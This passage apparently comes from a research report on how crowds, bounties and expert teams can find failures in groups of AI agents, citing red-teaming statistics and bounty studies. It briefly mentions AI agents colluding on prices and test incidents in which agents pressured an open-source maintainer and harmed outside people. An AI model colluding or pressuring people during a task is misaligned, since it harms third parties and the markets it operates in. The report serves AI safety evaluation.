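Outsiders could have found seven of the ten failures with enough time and money. The other three are the incidents with real targets, where most of the evidence was in private records. But the developers' access didn't guarantee they would notice a problem quickly, as the message board shows.

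None of the ten is a confirmed failure between agents that different companies use in ordinary business. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents under one organisation's control, agents from several organisations that follow agreed rules, and agents in open environments with no central authority. They warn that failures in the last two settings may be beyond any one organisation's control. Such failures may also be invisible to any one organisation, so their absence from the table is weak evidence that they are rare.

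Outsiders might find such failures with the method economists used to study German petrol stations. The economists inferred from price records which stations had adopted pricing software, by looking for sudden changes in how each station set prices. They could then compare margins without seeing the software or asking the companies for permission. The method works only where prices or similar data are available, and the software wasn't necessarily anything like today's AI agents. Still, an organiser could publish records from a marketplace and invite people to search them for signs of collusion.

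### Comparing crowds, teams and automation

No controlled study appears to have compared an open call with a dedicated team searching the same group of AI agents. The closest comparison is between manual and automated attacks on AI models. Mulla and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed the 214,271 attempts on 30 shared challenges mentioned earlier. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%, although only 5.2% of participants, or about 87 people, used automation. Manual approaches were sometimes much faster on challenges that needed creative reasoning.

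Participants chose their own methods, so this wasn't an experiment. Suppose experts succeed 70% of the time and beginners 45%, whichever method they use. If everyone who automates is an expert, automated approaches will succeed 70% of the time. If a tenth of the others are experts, manual approaches will succeed

*0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 45% = 47.5%*

of the time. These invented figures almost exactly reproduce the real gap, even though automation makes no difference in the example. Automation probably does help, but the comparison can't show by how much.

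All the participants also belonged to a crowd pursuing fixed goals, so the comparison says little about paid teams or new failures.

Anthropic compared coordinated and independent searches, though the searchers were AI agents looking for software flaws. One group coordinated its search, while other agents worked independently on separate sections of the code. According to Anderson, the two approaches found similar numbers of flaws for the same amount of text processed. This suggests that independent searchers can match a coordinated team if someone first divides the work between them.

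The result may not apply to multi-agent failures. Whoever reads a section of code can find a flaw contained in it, but price collusion arises between agents, so an organiser would have to divide up pairs or larger groups of agents rather than single agents.

### A backup to experts, or a source of new ideas?

A 2023 Rethink Priorities report said AI safety bounties might produce "a small number of novel insights" as a backup to expert testing. Its evidence included OpenAI's 2022 ChatGPT Feedback Contest, which drew 1,500 entries and gave 20 winners $500 each in credits. One researcher thought the entries added examples of known problems but taught OpenAI nothing valuable. The researcher mainly blamed the contest's design and suggested asking for several examples of each problem next time.

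The report also argues for involving outsiders, because they have fewer conflicts of interest than employees and a more varied group may find more varied problems. It cites a 2013 study of browser bounties by Finifter and others, who counted 31 awards that Chrome gave for clever or novel bugs. One outsider's attack led Google to review a whole Chrome component, which revealed several more flaws.

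The ten cases offer some support for both views. The three incidents with real targets favour the first, because an outsider could have reported only a fragment of each, at best. But even a fragment could be useful. If the open-source maintainer had reported the pressure to an organisation that could trace the account, the testers might have learned of the problem sooner.

Price collusion is better evidence for the second view. People who understood markets and had no role in developing the models found it. *Agents of Chaos* also drew on independent researchers and people from a dozen institutions. Outside knowledge clearly helped, and a developer that relied only on its own staff could easily have missed these failures.

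However, none of these outsiders was working for a bounty. Fish and colleagues had research support, and the participants in *Agents of Chaos* had agents that someone else had set up. A developer could get much of the same variety by giving grants or free access to researchers from many fields. An open call would add people whom nobody had thought to invite, but none of the ten cases tested how much such people would find with the same support.

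Rethink Priorities also suggested that one organisation could host models from several developers and let bounty hunters test them all. The proposal was for testing single models, but it may be even more useful for groups of agents. Entrants could put agents from rival developers in the same market without building the connections themselves, and the organiser could keep complete records of both sides of each interaction.

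Hosting would also help with a danger raised in the report, that bounty hunters might test powerful systems less carefully than professionals do. The OpenAI and Mythos 5 incidents make this more worrying, since professionals ran both tests and the tests still reached real targets. An organiser could cut hosted agents off from the internet, but would then miss failures that involve strangers' agents, like the one that put Ash on its arrests list.
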